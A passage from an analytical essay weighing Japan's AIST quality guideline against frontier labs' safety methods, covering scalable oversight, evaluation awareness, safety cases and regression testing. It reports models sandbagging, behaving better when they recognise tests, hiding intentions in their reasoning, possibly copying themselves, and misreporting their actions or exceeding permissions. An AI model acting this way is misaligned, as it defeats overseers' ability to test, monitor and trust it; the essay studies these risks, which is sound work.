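The exclusion matters because so much of the Guideline depends on knowing the right answers, which developers use to label data, measure correctness and check for drift. Suppose a reviewer gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no judgements right. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, will agree with the reviewer in only 87.6 per cent of cases. A model that copies the reviewer's judgements, mistakes included, will score 100 per cent, so a test based on this reviewer would favour the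 worse model.

The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how people can supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. A game is an easy case because the final score shows who won even if nobody understands the moves. A long piece of research or a large computer program may have no such score, or its faults may appear only years later.

The fourth edition of AIST's guidelines says that the method can apply to learning by trial and error where developers have right answers for part of the problem, for example when a program learns to operate a machine and people know which operations are forbidden. Much of frontier safety is similar, because people can check whether an agent opened a file without permission even if they can't check its new proof. For forbidden acts that leave a clear trace, AIST's approach of listing risks, covering them with tests and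 watching for them in service still makes sense.

It works badly when harm is hidden in the quality of a model's work. Anthropic's list of risks includes "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse than it could across many tasks. No single output would be a forbidden act, and a reviewer weaker than the model could hardly tell a deliberate flaw from an accidental one.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common safety standards that limit how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. Society could adjust these standards as safety techniques improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if they could no longer understand what it was able to do. Three years earlier, AIST's committee had found that its methods stopped working at roughly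 the same point, though it was considering games, not a loss of human control.

### A model that recognises the test

The Guideline assumes that a component behaves in use as it did in testing if the test data resemble real use. This assumption is safe for a camera, which processes a picture the same way whoever took it. But a frontier model can sometimes detect from context that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so it may behave differently in real use.

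In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested, which is evidence that this awareness affects behaviour.

This undermines the statistics that make a test useful. The heater shop's 299 faultless answers put the limit on the error rate at 1 per cent. If the model recognised 20.6 per cent of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 237 of them count, and the limit rises to about 1.3 per cent. If it recognised 90 per cent, about 30 tests would count, and the limit would be 9.5 per cent. The developer can't just discard the recognised tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. It could also be better at recognising the tests about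 the most dangerous behaviour.

The 2025 figure comes from a single training run and is a poor guide to the rate in a current model. Anthropic and OpenAI still treat the problem as open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines include tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

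AIST's committee considered only cheating by people. The fourth edition warns clients and developers against training a model on the test data or otherwise working merely to pass the inspection. OpenAI recommends a related precaution for models, which is to keep their step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automatic graders used in training. A model that gets better marks for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions, and developers would then lose one of their best means of monitoring it.

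AIST's requirements for monitoring and records in service are more useful for a frontier model than its requirements for testing. A model has the least reason to suspect a test in real use, so a lab can compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests and treat any difference as a warning. This comparison needs complete records that the model cannot alter, and OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can change afterwards. But the comparison finds a difference only after the model has misbehaved in use, which may be acceptable for a poor sales forecast but not for a model that could copy itself elsewhere.

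### Safety cases

The safety case, another method from safety engineering, has reached frontier AI independently of AIST. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and the car standard ISO 26262 also requires them.

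*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for companies that train the most capable models. These companies should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on such a system, which are the main readers of AIST's Generative AI Guideline.

OpenAI took up the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power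 is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

In the procedure Bu describes, the training team writes the case, which covers the model's training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team then writes a dissent, looking for gaps and separately estimating the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines do not cover a model's deployment inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence throughout training.

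The Guideline serves a similar purpose to a safety case. AIST considers the aim of its work to be explaining quality in a form that others can accept later. The Guideline prescribes tasks for each level, and a company that has done them has met the level. These tasks are easier to check than a free argument, but they may not suit an unusual system. A safety case starts from a claim and can use any evidence that supports it. This approach can suit any system, but whoever writes the case may collect only favorable evidence.

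A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible protection against this kind of assumption. AIST's guidelines have no equivalent, since the client who reviews the developer's proposed level also saves money if the level is low.

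Anthropic's August report is structured much like a safety case, as a chain of numbered claims. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive flaws in their aims that it doesn't know about. It supports this with four narrower claims, whose conclusions range from "unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can together provide strong support if they are largely independent. But if a model recognised its tests, that could weaken both the evidence from earlier models and the assessment of current ones, so the four claims together would provide less support than they seem to. AIST's guidelines can't supply probabilities either, because they don't attach failure rates to their levels.

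Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. This is almost the same as the internal quality that AIST calls "sufficiency of problem domain analysis", and AIST's graded requirements already list what a developer must do before claiming it. This part of the Guideline would fit most easily into a frontier safety case.

### Why a lab might use AIST's methods

The best argument for borrowing from AIST is that frontier labs are now writing the kind of rules that the Guideline's committee spent years developing. The labs want written evidence before a model moves to its next stage, layers of protection that don't depend on the model, and tests after every change. AIST has turned such ideas into forms that companies have filled in for real industrial plants.

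Regression testing is one method that would work for a frontier model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done and at staying within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. AIST's rules for updates are meant to catch this kind of loss. They work even though nobody can write a full specification for the model, because the tests only have to show whether the new version is worse than the old one.

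Qunomon could also provide shared measurements. OpenAI prefers to base its proposed limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist considers perplexity values hard to compare between labs, and that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own figures because they come from internal code. Qunomon already has a perplexity package that anyone can run. A common package would remove differences in the calculation, but outsiders would still need access to the model, and perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, which will have to settle such questions.

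### Why a lab might not

The best argument against applying the Guideline to a frontier model is that its most distinctive methods would break down. Assigning an AISL requires a known use, measuring coverage requires a list of conditions, and measuring correctness requires right answers. The whole test stage assumes that a component behaves the same when nobody is testing it. A frontier model can violate all four assumptions. AIST also has no requirements for trained models at AISL 3 and 4, so its requirements stop short of the harms that worry the labs most.

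The methods that would work for a frontier model are mostly older than the Guideline. A lab can take fault trees, independent safeguards and safety cases directly from the industries that developed them, and hire engineers who have used them. OpenAI already draws on general management standards, including ISO 42001, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. AIST deliberately leaves out the organisational side of quality management, such as responsibilities and resources, whereas vetoes and written dissent are central to OpenAI's new rules.

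Borrowing AISLs could do harm. If a lab announced that its agent met AISL 1, customers might take this as a promised failure rate, which no AISL is. The similarity to ASL would make that misunderstanding more likely. The assumptions behind the level also may not hold for an agent.

This objection is convincing for the levels and the requirements on training data. It is weaker for the rules on reuse, regression and safeguards, because a reviewer can check whether their stated conditions are met. A lab that applied these rules honestly would often find that it could not rely on a safeguard or on old test records in its safety case, and would learn where the case needed more evidence.
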